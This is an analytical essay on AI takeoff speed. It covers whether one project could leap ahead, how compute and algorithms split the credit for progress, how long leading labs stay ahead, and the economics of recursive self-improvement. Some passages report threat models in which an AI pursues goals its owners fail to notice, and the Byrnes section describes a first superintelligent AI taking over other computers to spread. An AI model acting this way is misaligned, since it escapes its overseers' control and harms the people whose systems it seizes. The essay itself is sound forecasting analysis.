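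I've left out the disagreement between Yudkowsky and Hanson over ten insights or thousands of improvements because neither said clearly enough what would count as an insight. Someone who favours Yudkowsky can credit progress to well under ten insights, including neural networks, attention and reinforcement learning. Hanson's supporters can cite Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, who has said that GPT-4 improved on its predecessor through a great many small changes. But GPT-4 also used far more computing power, so the small changes may not account for most of the improvement.

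### Dividing the credit

Between 2012 and 2023, the computing power used to train leading language models rose roughly ten-millionfold, or about 23 doublings. The estimated 22,000× gain from algorithms adds another 14 doublings, of which the transformer accounts for 8.5. So computing power supplied about 62 percent of the doublings, the transformer 22 percent, and other algorithmic improvements 16 percent.

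If AI progress came mainly from more computing power, it looks gradual, because computing power grew through better chips and steadily larger budgets. *Is there "Secret Sauce" in Large Language Model Development?* (2026) seems to support this view, finding that algorithmic progress shared across the industry explains only 3 to 10 percent of the differences in performance among 809 models. But those models vary enormously in size, which leaves less of the difference for other factors to explain. Shared progress was still substantial, since the same analysis finds that it made a given amount of computation 7.5 times more effective.

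If we credit the simple design, Yudkowsky's view looks better, because one change made all that computation far more useful for almost every task. But much of the transformer's 352× gain appears only at large scale. In the smallest models, the transformer and all the later refinements together were worth about 8×, or three doublings. The other gains needed both a better design and more computers, so they can't be divided into a share for each.

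The same problem is more extreme for engineering details. Suppose a small fix prevents a huge training run from failing halfway through. If researchers tested the fix by removing it from a small model, which would never have failed anyway, it would seem worthless, even though the company would lose the whole huge model without it.

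## When could one project leap ahead of the rest?

The transformer was probably the most valuable advance in language models since 2012, but it didn't put its inventors far ahead. Researchers at Google published the design in 2017, and a year later OpenAI, a much smaller organisation, used it for the first GPT model. A local takeoff, in which one project overtakes everyone else, takes more than a large discovery. The argument for one has five premises:

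1. A large advance in AI remains for someone to find.
2. It makes a system better at nearly everything.
3. One project finds it well before the others.
4. Rivals can't quickly copy it or find a substitute.
5. The project has enough computing power to use it.

If intelligence depends on a few general mechanisms, the first two premises are easier to believe, but the other three still need separate support.

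### Three rare things at once

In *What Are Reasonable AI Fears?* (Quillette, 2023), Hanson argued that it is rare for an advance to be very lumpy, to improve abilities broadly, or to be both powerful and kept secret by one project for long, so an advance that combines all three should be rarer still. He pointed out that even the industrial revolution and the computer age, though fast, didn't depend much on single inventions that changed everything at once.

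He put the chance of the whole "foom" scenario at much less than 1 percent. But his version also required the AI to start pursuing goals of its own, those goals to change radically, and its owners not to notice. A company could leap ahead with an obedient AI, so the chance of some kind of local takeoff must be higher than his figure.

The three rare properties also tend to go together. Suppose one advance in ten is very large, one in ten is broad, and one in ten stays secret for years. If these properties were unrelated, one advance in 1,000 would have all three. But an advance that improves nearly everything is usually large for that reason. If half of the very large advances are broad, and a fifth of those stay secret, one advance in 100 has all three. A field that makes 100 advances then has a 63 percent chance of producing at least one such advance, compared with 10 percent if the properties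 were unrelated. These numbers are invented, but they show how much Hanson's conclusion depends on how the three properties are related, which he doesn't estimate.

AI Impacts has a separate doubt about the idea that one simple algorithm is missing. Many inventions are simple, but sudden jumps in technology are rare, so simplicity alone is a poor reason to expect a jump. We would need evidence that intelligence is unusually simple even among inventions, and that very simple inventions tend to cause jumps.

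### How far ahead one discovery puts a project

Suppose methods for training AI will eventually become 1,000 times more efficient. This could take three steps of 10× each, or a thousand steps of 0.69 percent, because 1.00693 multiplied by itself a thousand times is also about 1,000. If one project takes a step in secret while its rivals go on improving at their usual rate, it stays ahead for:

lead in years = log(size of the step) / log(rivals' improvement per year)

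If rivals improve 3× a year, a 10× step gives a project a lead of 2.1 years, while a 0.69 percent step gives it a lead of 2.3 days. The total progress is the same whether it comes in large steps or small ones.

| Size of the step | Lead if rivals improve 3× a year | Lead if rivals improve 20× a year |
|---|---|---|
| 0.69% | 2.3 days | 20 hours |
| 1.2× | 2 months | 3 weeks |
| 2× | 7.6 months | 2.8 months |
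| 10× | 2.1 years | 9 months |

The three larger steps come from Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* quotes him as writing in 2025 that leading companies often find gains of about 1.2×, sometimes 2×, and occasionally 10×. Steven Byrnes, who wrote the post, suspects that some of these gains only make up for new problems. For example, a company using 60 percent of its chips' capacity might buy more chips and see the figure drop to 40 percent, because the chips spend longer waiting for one another. If clever programming restores it to 60 percent, the company might record a 1.5× gain, although it uses each chip no better than it did before the purchase.

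The faster rate in the table estimates catch-up progress, which is how quickly the computation needed to reach an already achieved level of ability falls. This rate is more relevant to a rival, which only has to match what the leader has done. *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year*, from MIRI, the research institute Yudkowsky co-founded, gets 60× from one calculation and 16× from another. It predicts about 20× over the next year, with an 80 percent chance of between 2× and 200×. Across that range, a 10× discovery would equal between five months and more than three years of catch-up progress.

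Small steps also tend to even out between projects. If ten equally good projects keep their discoveries secret and the thousand small steps fall among them at random, each project will find about 100 and roughly double its efficiency. The luckiest will typically find about 115, which puts it a month ahead of the average if efficiency grows 3× a year. If there are instead three 10× steps, at least seven of the ten projects will find none.

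Hanson's thousands of small improvements make a lucky leap very unlikely, but a project with a lasting advantage, such as better researchers, could still build a large lead gradually. Finding 333 more improvements than its rivals would put it 10× ahead, the same lead that one big discovery would give it.

### Simple discoveries are easier to copy

The kind of advance that would give a project the biggest lead may also be the hardest to keep secret. If the missing piece is one simple idea, a researcher who changes jobs can take it with them. The AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt thinks a 30-page guide could explain much of the core of modern language models. A thousand small improvements, many of which work only in combination, would be much harder to take. Someone who believes that intelligence has few parts therefore has more reason to expect large discoveries, but also to expect that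 they will spread to other projects.

Companies seem to have some valuable secrets. *Is there "Secret Sauce" in Large Language Model Development?* estimates how much more large developers get out of a given amount of training computation than small developers do. It puts DeepSeek's advantage at 2.3× and Microsoft's at about 60×. If efficiency improves 3× a year, a 60× advantage would equal nearly four years of progress.

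Yet Microsoft didn't lead the industry. OpenAI's GPT-4.5 had the top score in early 2025, and computing power accounted for 80 to 90 percent of the performance of the best models. Know-how made much more difference to small models, which were Microsoft's speciality. Some of that apparent efficiency may come from training small models on the answers of larger ones, since the estimates count only the small model's own computation. Some models were about 40 times more efficient than others from the same company, so a developer can't always repeat its own best work.

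Rivals can also catch up by stealing the leader's model. *Against racing to AGI* (2025) argues that the leading AI companies probably won't soon be secure enough to rule out theft by a determined government. Complexity would then no longer protect the leader, because a thief who copies a trained model gets all its parts at once, however many there are. The paper also argues that a decisive advantage over a nuclear power might require a lead big enough to undermine its nuclear deterrent, which is far more than a lead on benchmarks.

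Smaller developers could fall far behind if companies can keep their improvements secret. *Two AI Metrics Diverged* (2026) accepts that companies might do this, through private data or methods that work only with their own hardware and software. It concludes that cheaper models still catch up in the long run, as long as progress shared across the field doesn't stop completely. That offers some reassurance if the race is slow, but much less if the leader needs only a year to get beyond anyone's reach.

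### Who could afford to use it?

A new method might need so much computing power that its inventor can't take full advantage of it. The transformer's advantage over LSTMs, for instance, grew with scale. Gundlach and colleagues measured an advantage of up to 29× in small experiments and estimated about 77× at the computing power that leading models used in 2017.

If the next big advance behaves the same way, a small project that discovers it will see a moderate gain, far smaller than that of a large company that copies it. That would make a local takeoff from a small share of the world's resources unlikely. But scale could also help a large company that makes the discovery itself, because rivals who try the method on small models may not think it worth copying.

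Forethought's *Notes on Implications of Scale-Dependent Algorithms* finds that scale-dependent algorithmic advances could be part of a plausible argument for or against a software intelligence explosion, depending on what else one assumes. In such an explosion, AI rapidly improves its own software without more chips.

### When the last part makes the difference

A leap doesn't require intelligence to have few parts. Suppose an AI system does a job in ten stages, with a separate part for each, and the job fails if any stage fails. Nine of the parts work 99 percent of the time, and the tenth works only 10 percent of the time. If the failures are independent, the chance of success is:

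0.99⁹ × 0.10 = 0.09

An engineer who brings the tenth part up to 99 percent raises this to 0.99¹⁰, or 90 percent.

The earlier repairs may have been just as hard. If all ten parts had started at 10 percent, each repair would have made success 9.9 times as likely, but hardly anyone would have noticed most of them. After seven repairs, the system would still have succeeded only about once in a thousand attempts. Its success rate would have been about 1 percent after eight repairs, 9 percent after nine, and 90 percent after ten.

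The size of this lead depends on how many good parts rivals have. A rival with the same nine good parts is also at 9 percent, and will jump to 90 percent as soon as it copies the last repair or works out its own. A rival with two bad parts is at about 1 percent, and copying the repair takes it only to 9 percent. Hanson expects firms to buy and sell modules, so most would have the same nine. A company that developed everything in secret might be several parts ahead, and outsiders might not realise until the last part worked.

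Ngo's point that people can make up for what an AI lacks applies here too, and their help can eliminate the jump in success. If a person does the tenth stage with 99 percent reliability, the combined system already succeeds 90 percent of the time. AI Impacts gives the example of drivers, who use computers to navigate while still doing the steering. But a computer with fast reactions that can't drive safely doesn't help in this way, because a human driver can't use its speed.

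Speed could therefore still jump when the last stage of a job is automated. Suppose a job has ten stages, each of which takes a person an hour and an AI 36 seconds. With nine stages automated, the job takes about 65 minutes, nearly all of it spent on the human stage. Automating that stage cuts the total to six minutes. If the job is AI research, the first project to automate the last stage might make a good deal of progress before its rivals do the same.

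AI Impacts also gives an economic reason to expect fewer such jumps. If a gun became 100 times as useful once its bullets exceeded 500 metres a second, manufacturers would be willing to spend nearly 100 times as much to reach that speed. The first gun to reach it would be far better but also far more expensive, so buyers would see little jump in value for money. This assumes that manufacturers know where the threshold is. Companies building the ten-part system probably would, since anyone could see which part kept failing, and they would all be working on it.

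### Byrnes's brain in a basement

Byrnes makes the most detailed recent case that something large is still missing. In *Foom & Doom 1* (2025), he predicts that language models will never found and run a large company without human help, and that a different kind of AI that learns more like the brain will replace them. He thinks there is a "simple(ish) core of intelligence" that language models lack, and that companies make up for its absence with enormous computing power and engineering.

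Once the new kind of AI does anything impressive, Byrnes expects it to need between 0 and 30 person-years of further research to reach superintelligence, meaning that it figures things out much better and faster than people in essentially every field. Thirty person-years is two years' work for a team of 15. In *AI 2027*, a well-known scenario of rapid progress with language models, closing the same gap takes millions of person-years. Byrnes also guesses that training would take about a thousandth of the computation that went into GPT-4, perhaps on something like a single gaming graphics card.

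Byrnes expects the gap to be small because of how the new AI would learn. Language models start by imitating human writing, which makes them capable quickly but gives them little to imitate beyond what people already know. A brain-like AI would have to work things out for itself, as AlphaZero did with board games. Byrnes thinks most of the difficulty is in getting such a system to human level. After that, its developers could make it larger, run it faster and copy it.

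In this account, unlike Yudkowsky's, the AI doesn't have to improve itself. Byrnes thinks an AI that could do excellent AI research would already be excellent at everything else, so the important change would have happened by then. He also can't think of an obstacle that would let an AI do impressive work but keep it from superintelligence through hundreds of person-years of effort, and he challenges anyone who expects a smooth takeoff to name one.

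He predicts that language models will fall short but doesn't argue for this in the post, although the rest of his argument depends heavily on it. His main evidence for a missing core is the human cortex, where a common learning rule seems to work alongside a good deal of built-in structure. He concedes that breakthroughs in valuable technologies could rarely have come years earlier. His exceptions include wheels on suitcases and Judea Pearl's methods for working out what causes what, which were simple but came only after decades of confusion.

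Byrnes's low estimate of the computing power needed also makes a lasting lead less likely. If a few chips are enough, then by his own count tens of thousands of groups could train a superintelligence once they knew how, and the leader would have only a short time before others followed. Byrnes thinks a short time is enough, because the first such AI could take over other computers and use them to take over more. His argument then depends on what the AI would do and how badly other people would defend their computers, as well as on how intelligence works.

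Byrnes also expects almost nobody to use the new AI before it becomes superintelligent. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) distinguishes how fast AI's abilities improve from how fast those abilities change the economy. People who expect a gradual takeoff generally think the two speeds will stay close, while those who expect a rapid one think they could diverge. In Byrnes's scenario, they would diverge about as far as they could, since the developers would hardly have finished testing the system before it became superintelligent.

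### Weaker versions first

Greenblatt replied in the comments on Byrnes's post that a weaker version of any new method would come first. Researchers wouldn't yet have found the most efficient way to implement it, and they would probably combine the early version with language models. The new method could then add to existing progress instead of replacing everything at once.

He also expects the early versions to run on large clusters of computers. He thinks that more than a year before anyone can train a superintelligence on a gaming card, someone will use a far bigger machine to train a system that can automate large parts of AI research. Byrnes asked for an obstacle that would take time to overcome, and inefficiency would be one. An AI might at first need 1,000 times as much computation as a human brain uses in a lifetime, and researchers would have to bring that down.

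Greenblatt doesn't accept that a method with a simple core can be developed quickly, either. Even if 30 pages would be enough to explain language models, it took many years of research to make them as good as they are. Byrnes later reviewed this history and concluded that, apart from the transformer and a correction to the balance between model size and the amount of training text, better learning algorithms had contributed less than a 10× improvement since 2018. He took this as weak evidence that researchers soon get close to the best that a method allows. But researchers didn't find the correction he excludes until 2022, even though many capable people had a strong financial reason to find it sooner.

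They also disagreed about what to learn from Go. Greenblatt pointed out that Go programs took years to improve from the level of ordinary players to that of champions. He estimated that AlphaZero needed 30 to 300 times as much computation to go from a skilled human level to a strongly superhuman one, a rise of about 5.5 standard deviations among human players. He expects AI in general to gain only about 1.2 standard deviations for each tenfold increase in computation when it is near the level of the best humans. At that rate, a rise of 5.5 standard deviations would take nearly 40,000 times as much computation.

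An increase of that size needn't take long if the computers already exist. Suppose researchers get a new method working on ten chips, and a company has 100,000 chips that it now uses for language models. The company could give the new method 10,000 times as much computing power without building anything. Greenblatt acknowledges that existing data centres could make this stage fast. His reply depends on developers using large clusters from the start, which would leave less room for a sudden increase later. That seems likely if a big company makes the discovery, and less likely if a small group makes it in an area big companies are ignoring.

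Byrnes doubted that imitation would help the new method much. He argued that a person with a device in their head that made them repeat whatever they heard would probably learn less, because they would stop asking what it meant. Greenblatt answered that people do learn from imitation, and that engineers could use human data in ways the brain doesn't. The history of AI supports Greenblatt, since developers have combined imitation with other kinds of learning whenever it helped, but nobody can check whether it would help a method that doesn't exist yet.

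Greenblatt and Byrnes disagree less about speed than this suggests. Greenblatt thinks takeoff will most likely last from six months to a few years, with some chance of about a decade, while Byrnes expects two years at most. They disagree more about how much people would see beforehand and whether a small group could bring it about.

### Evolution and the steam engine

Another commenter used evolution to argue against a sudden leap. Evolution works through small changes, so each step towards the human brain had to be useful by itself, or at least harmless. If the brain's learning method contains 20 innovations, AI researchers should also get something useful from the first few. They might build an AI about as capable as an unskilled worker, for example, or one that is very expensive to run. But the commenter admitted that one of the 20 might supply most of the value.

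Someone else replied with the example of the steam engine. Engineers developed it gradually from cruder machines that worked, but anyone who takes a modern engine apart and copies it piece by piece may have nothing that runs until the last piece is in place. Researchers who copy the brain would be in the same position, because they can study its parts in any order. This case is like the ten-part system, and it resembles Hanson's exception for brain scans.

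The right comparison depends on how people make the discovery. If they copy the brain without understanding it, the steam engine is a good comparison, and success might come suddenly. If they work out the principles one at a time and test each in a working program, they are more like the engineers who developed the engine, and the early versions should do something. Nearly all successful AI research so far has been of the second kind. Byrnes can still reply that a half-finished brain-like AI might work in the laboratory but be worse than a language model at everything it does, so hardly anyone would pay attention to it.

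### Would a new method continue the old trend?

Scott Alexander, who writes the blog Astral Codex Ten, agrees that AI may need a new kind of method but doubts that this would change the forecast much. In *New Paradigms Won't Save You*, from May 2026, he first estimates how long the wait might be with Lindy's law, a rule of thumb that something which has lasted for T years will probably last about T more. On this rule, the chance that the wait ends within the next t years is:

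t / (T + t)

The transformer was nine years old when Alexander wrote, so an equally important advance would have a 50 percent chance of arriving within nine years and a 25 percent chance within three. For an advance as important as modern deep learning, which he dates to 2010, the 25 percent point is about five years away. This rule uses only the date of the earlier advance and ignores everything else we know about AI. Alexander thinks it probably overestimates the wait, because far more people now work on the problem.

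He then argues that companies won't adopt a new method while adding computing power to the old one still improves results. If language models stop improving, companies will spend a few months trying out ideas they already have, and progress will continue from where it left off, at about the same rate. On this account, the new method causes no leap, and several companies try it at once.

The claim that progress would continue from the same level is reasonable, because new methods usually start out promising but worse than existing ones, and people switch only when the new method becomes slightly better. The two are therefore about equal at the switch. But there is no similar guarantee that the rate of progress will stay the same. If the old method improves 3× a year, and a new one starts 100 times less efficient but improves 30× a year, the new method gains 10× on the old one each year and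 catches up after two years. Someone who tracks only the best available system would see no jump at that point, but a year later the new method would be ten times ahead of the old trend.

Reasoning models are a recent example of a change in the rate of progress. Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) examined four measures of AI ability, found strong evidence of acceleration on three, and attributed it to reasoning models. This is a milder case than the one Byrnes has in mind, because reasoning models built on language models rather than replacing them.

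If Alexander is right, a large company is also more likely to take the lead than a small group in a basement. He notes that developers took five years to get from the transformer to ChatGPT, mostly because they had to scale up the transformer. The leading companies now have the computers, so any of them that bet on a new method in 2030 could quickly use it to train a very large model. In the example, a company that started work on the new method two years before it matched the old one would have a real advantage over a company that waited until the new method proved better.

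## How long do leading AI projects stay ahead in practice?

In March 2023, OpenAI's GPT-4 took first place on the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one score, and kept it for 352 days. Anthropic's Claude 3 Opus passed it in February 2024, and no model since has led for even 100 days. Epoch AI counts 17 leaders between then and June 2026, which held first place for a median of about seven weeks.

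A seven-week lead is small. If algorithms become three times as efficient each year, seven weeks of progress makes them about 1.16× as efficient, and Amodei says leading companies often find individual improvements of 1.2×.

These figures are for individual models, so they understate how long a company stays ahead when it replaces its own top model. OpenAI's o1-mini led for 96 days from September 2024, and then OpenAI's o1 led for another 98, so the company was in front for more than six months. Some changes at the top are also too small to mean much. In October 2025, GPT-5 Pro replaced GPT-5 with a score of 150.5 against 150.0, but the uncertainty range around each score was at least nine points wide.

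The lead has changed repeatedly since June. In November 2026 Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 passed Google's Gemini 4 Carbon on a separate index run by the firm Artificial Analysis, according to PYMNTS's *Anthropic’s Claude Tops AI Rankings as OpenAI Limits Cyber Model*. The forecasting site FutureSearch says companies release new models every two to six weeks.

### How far behind are open-weight models?

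Anyone can download an open-weight model and run it on their own computers, so the time these models take to catch up with the leading ones is a rough measure of how long a few companies can keep an ability to themselves.

Jack Edwards and Luke Emberson of Epoch AI estimate that open-weight models lagged the best models of any kind by an average of four months between January and May 2026. For each day, they compared the best open-weight model with earlier leading models to find the last date when the leader wasn't significantly better. The lag rose to six months when they required the open-weight model to have the higher score. For example, Kimi K2.6, which the Chinese company Moonshot released in April 2026, scored 151.6, below the 153.5 that Google's Gemini 3 Pro had scored five months earlier.

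The gap looks larger when measured in points. It averaged eight points, about the difference between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5, which OpenAI released eight and a half months apart. Edwards and Emberson also warn that their estimate may be too low, because developers of open-weight models seem to tune them more heavily for public benchmarks.

Other measures give similar results, with longer lags on some of the harder tasks:

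| What the test measures | Lag of the best open-weight models |
|---|---|
| General ability, on Epoch's index | 4 months, or 6 on the stricter test |
| Length of task a model can complete | 4.4 months |
| Short cybersecurity tasks | 4 to 5 months |
| Long attacks on simulated networks | About 7 months |
| Judging furniture assembly from photos | About 7 months |

The second figure comes from Mozilla, the nonprofit behind the Firefox browser, which campaigns for open models. Tom's Hardware's *China's open-weight AI models are now just 4 months behind* notes that Mozilla's technology chief called the report partly advocacy. The cybersecurity results come from the British government's AI Security Institute. The Decoder's *Open-weight models now match frontier cyber performance from just four months ago* reports that the institute had found a lag of six to ten months for most of 2025 and considers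 the network test weaker evidence because it used fewer scenarios. The furniture result is from Epoch AI's *Open-weight models*.

People who can download an open-weight model may not have the hardware to run it. Moonshot's Kimi K3 takes up about 1.56 terabytes, and Tom's Hardware reports that Mozilla's recommended setup uses at least 64 specialised chips. In Mozilla's comparison, the best open-weight model that fits on one server scored 10 points below the top model, and the best that fits on one chip scored 23 points below. So a small group is more than four months behind, even if it can download the files for free.

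By early November 2026 a newer version, Kimi K3.1 Pro, had beaten OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on a test of financial research, according to PYMNTS's *Open Models Crowd the Top as Kimi and Mistral Match the Frontier*. One test in one field doesn't show that the general gap has closed.

### How reasoning models spread

Reasoning models are a good test of how quickly rivals match a large advance, because OpenAI released the first prominent one on a known date and other developers soon released their own.

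| Date | Release | Days after o1-preview |
|---|---|---|
| 12 September 2024 | OpenAI's o1-preview | 0 |
| 20 November 2024 | A preview of DeepSeek's R1 | 69 |
| 28 November 2024 | Alibaba's QwQ preview, with open weights | 77 |
| 19 December 2024 | Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash Thinking | 98 |
| 20 January 2025 | DeepSeek-R1, with open weights and a paper | 130 |
| 24 February 2025 | Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 165 |

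OpenAI said publicly that it had used reinforcement learning to teach the model to reason, and that results improved with more training and more time to think. But it didn't publish the training method, and it hid the model's full reasoning from users, partly to protect its competitive advantage.

DeepSeek's paper supplied much of what was missing. Its engineers had a model attempt each problem several times, then rewarded the attempts that scored above the group's average. At first, the scores depended on little more than whether the final answer was correct and in the right format. The model's score on a set of American competition mathematics problems rose from 15.6 to 71 percent, close to what OpenAI had reported for an early version of o1.

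After that, other developers could take a shortcut by training on reasoning generated by an existing model. A smaller model that DeepSeek trained on R1's reasoning scored 72.6 percent on the same problems, while a model of that size trained directly with reinforcement learning scored 47 percent. Within weeks, Niklas Muennighoff and colleagues had trained a reasoning model in 26 minutes on 16 chips, using just 1,000 worked examples collected from Google's model. This worked because they started with a capable open-weight model that had already cost far more to train.

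DeepSeek's R1 followed OpenAI's o1-preview in four months, though it didn't fully catch up with OpenAI's best. *Is the gap between open and closed models growing?* compares this with GPT-4, whose level open-weight models took more than a year to reach. Open-weight reasoning models took longer to become useful at work. *Are Open Models Catching Up?* (Cloutier, Kan et al., 2026) claims that nobody used R1 for economically valuable work, whereas models from the summer of 2026 could do many of the coding jobs that had made Anthropic's revenue grow so fast. "Nobody" is surely an exaggeration, but it is clearly easier to copy a lab's method than to build a product as useful as the lab's own.

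OpenAI's private lead was probably longer than four months. Reuters reported in November 2023 that the company had a project called Q*, which could solve some school-level mathematics problems. It later reported that Q* had become OpenAI's work on reasoning. If both reports are right, at least 14 months passed between OpenAI's first promising results and R1.

### Models that companies keep to themselves

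Benchmarks usually include a model only after its developer releases it, and companies wait for different lengths of time. The real gap between two companies is:

private lead = public lead + leader's waiting time − rival's waiting time

Suppose a company releases a model two months before its rival releases an equally good one. If the leader had used its model internally for five months before release and the rival had used its own for one, the private lead was six months. If both had waited five months, the lead was two months. So secrecy makes public rankings out of date, but they mislead about who is ahead only when some companies wait longer than others to release their models.

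In April 2026, Anthropic announced that Claude Mythos Preview could find software flaws by itself, and Project Glasswing partners used it before the public could. Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026) reports that 21 organisations disclosed about 1,500 serious flaws in June, more than 3.5 times the monthly record before Mythos. The timing suggests that a restricted model was already having a large effect, though it doesn't prove that Mythos found all the flaws. OpenAI later limited GPT-6 Cyber to approved security customers. According to PYMNTS, GPT-6 Cyber had found 81 previously unknown serious flaws in Firefox during testing.

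A company's internal use of its own models is harder to see. A chart published by OpenAI shows its researchers' typical spending on AI rising from around $150 a day in July 2026 to about $600 in late August. Willison (2026), a programmer who writes about language models, guesses that staff had just gained access to the model that OpenAI released in September as GPT-6 Astra. If he is right, they had it for a little over a month before any customer did, which is most of the seven weeks that a typical leader stays ahead.

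### Why followers catch up

A rival can follow a leading AI project for less money than the leader spent, because most research fails. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI used only about 10 percent of its research and development computing power in 2024 for the final training of models it released. Most of the rest went to experiments. A rival that learns which experiments worked can skip many of the others.

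A competitor can learn the leader's methods from a published paper, as many developers did from DeepSeek's, or by training on the leader's answers, as Muennighoff's team did with Google's. It can also hire the people who did the work, as Meta did in June 2025 with Trapit Bansal, who had helped develop o1 at OpenAI. The leader can slow this down by publishing less, hiding its models' reasoning and restricting who can use them, but it can't easily hide that something is possible. Once OpenAI had released o1-preview, its competitors knew that the approach worked and was worth a lot of money.

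Computing power is harder to copy, which favours a few large companies over everyone else but doesn't necessarily put any one of them far ahead of the others.

### Could AI researchers improve every part at once?

Hanson doubts that one project could improve thousands of parts quickly, but a company running enough AI researchers might be able to. Suppose a system has 2,000 parts and each needs a month of expert work. A team of 100 people would take 20 months. If the company could run 2,000 equally skilled AI researchers, they would finish in one month.

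This would be a serious problem for Hanson, because a leap could then happen even if he is right about how minds are built. Dean Ball, a policy writer who has since joined OpenAI, expects something similar. In *On Recursive Self-Improvement (Part I)*, he predicts that AI agents will expand each leading company's effective workforce from thousands to hundreds of thousands, and that this will be well under way within a year or two.

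A contest to train a small language model called NanoGPT as quickly as possible is a useful small-scale example of Hanson's world. People made the training 33 times faster in 82 steps, an average of about 4.4 percent each. METR, a nonprofit that tests AI systems, estimated that each 1 percent improvement had taken about 16 hours of human work, most of it on ideas that failed. It then gave six AI models up to $10,000 each to improve on an already well-tuned version. The Decoder reported that AI agents had made only small contributions so far.

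*An Apple-Picking Model of AI R&D* (Cunningham and Shetty, 2026) compares an AI agent to a robot that picks only the low-hanging fruit. If AI researchers work that way, a thousand of them will solve the easy problems sooner but still won't solve the harder ones. Better models might, and the models METR tested are no longer the newest.

AI researchers also need chips to test their ideas. If a company has ten times as many researchers but the same number of chips, each researcher can run only a tenth as many experiments. The larger group might choose its experiments better, but nobody has good evidence on how far careful thinking can replace testing.

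Another limit comes from any parts that AI can't improve. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026), by Tom Cunningham and eight other economists, gives a simple case in which the computing costs of two necessary processes add up:

1/A = 1/A₁ + 1/A₂

Here A is overall efficiency, and A₁ and A₂ are the efficiencies of the two processes. If the two start out equal and AI makes the second 100 times more efficient, the total cost falls only by about half. Likewise, if a system has 1,000 parts that cost the same to run and AI makes 900 of them ten times more efficient, the whole system becomes 5.3 times more efficient. Even if those 900 parts cost nothing, the system would be only ten times as efficient. Cunningham and his colleagues therefore expect "growth spurts", in which progress speeds up until the parts AI hasn't improved hold it back.

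### What the companies report

Most of the evidence on AI systems that do research comes from the companies that sell them. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* (2026) describes how its staff went from copying short pieces of code out of a chatbot to using agents that edit whole files. *RSI Is the New AGI* reports the company's claim that Claude now writes 80 percent of its code, up from less than 5 percent before it introduced its coding tool. Anthropic also says each engineer adds about eight times as many lines of code a day as in 2024. These figures are self-reported, and lines of code are a poor measure of research because a good idea may need only a few.

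*The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* cites two other self-reported figures. Anthropic reported that in April 2026 Claude Mythos Preview made better decisions about AI research than human researchers 64 percent of the time, up from 50 percent for Claude models released in 2025. OpenAI said in July that the share of its research computing power spent on running AI models for coding had grown 100-fold in six months, though this doesn't show how much faster its research goes.

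The technology writer Ramez Naam is more sceptical. In *Where's the 'intelligence explosion'?* (2026), he reads OpenAI's results on real research tasks as flat, even though its models kept improving on general benchmarks.

### Does the feedback sustain itself?

Cunningham and his colleagues ask whether AI could keep speeding up AI progress if a company stopped adding people and chips. Their answer depends on following one improvement around a loop:

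- A model that scores one point higher on Epoch's index makes research more productive by some percentage.
- More productive research makes algorithms more efficient. Research effort and algorithmic efficiency have both roughly tripled each year, so the economists assume that 10 percent more effort eventually brings about 10 percent more efficiency.
- More efficient algorithms produce a better model. Tripling efficiency adds about seven points.

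If each one-point gain makes research 15 percent more productive, that added productivity produces about one more point, and the process continues indefinitely. Above 15 percent, progress accelerates by itself.

The economists roughly estimate that in recent years each point of improvement in AI models has raised staff productivity by 9 percent. Claude models gained 16 points between February 2025 and Claude Opus 4.8, and Anthropic's staff said that AI had made them about four times as productive, which is about 9 percent per point, compounded. At that rate, one point leads to a little over half a point more, then about a third, and so on until the effect fades, for a total of about 2.3 points including the first. AI would more than double the value of each improvement without setting off an explosion.

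This conclusion is fragile. The fourfold figure is self-reported, and the economists think it is very likely too high. Technical workers in a METR survey put their gains at only 1.4 to 2 times, and a twofold gain would mean 4.4 percent a point. But the 15 percent threshold assumes that algorithms become three times as efficient each year. If they become ten times as efficient, as another estimate in the paper has it, the threshold falls to about 7 percent, below the 9 percent estimate. The economists also think the return on each point has been rising, and two of them wrote in a note for METR (2026) that they couldn't rule out a long and rapid acceleration.

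Even a self-sustaining acceleration might be narrow. AI could become extremely good at tasks with quick, automatic checks, such as making code run faster, while improving much less at running a business. In *The Goodhart Singularity*, Reed (2026) questions the common assumption that general superintelligence would arrive soon after companies automate AI research. The number of parts in intelligence matters here too, because if research skill shares most of its machinery with other skills, they should all improve together. Otherwise, someone still has to improve the other skills.

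### When a short lead is enough

Hanson expects any feedback that helps one project to help its rivals nearly as much. The measured leads support him, since a company seven weeks behind would have its own AI researchers seven weeks later. But the gap in ability can grow even if the lead stays at seven weeks. If AI researchers made the leader's progress ten times faster, the leader would make 70 weeks' worth of progress at the old rate before its rival sped up too. If they only doubled its speed, it would make 14 weeks' worth.

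Whether 16 months of progress would let one company overtake everyone else depends on what AI could do by then. But the company probably wouldn't be the small project that Hanson and Yudkowsky argued about in 2008, because the number of AI researchers a project can run depends on how many chips it has. Tom's Hardware reports that Kimi K3 needs at least eight advanced chips to run at all, and several servers to handle heavy use.
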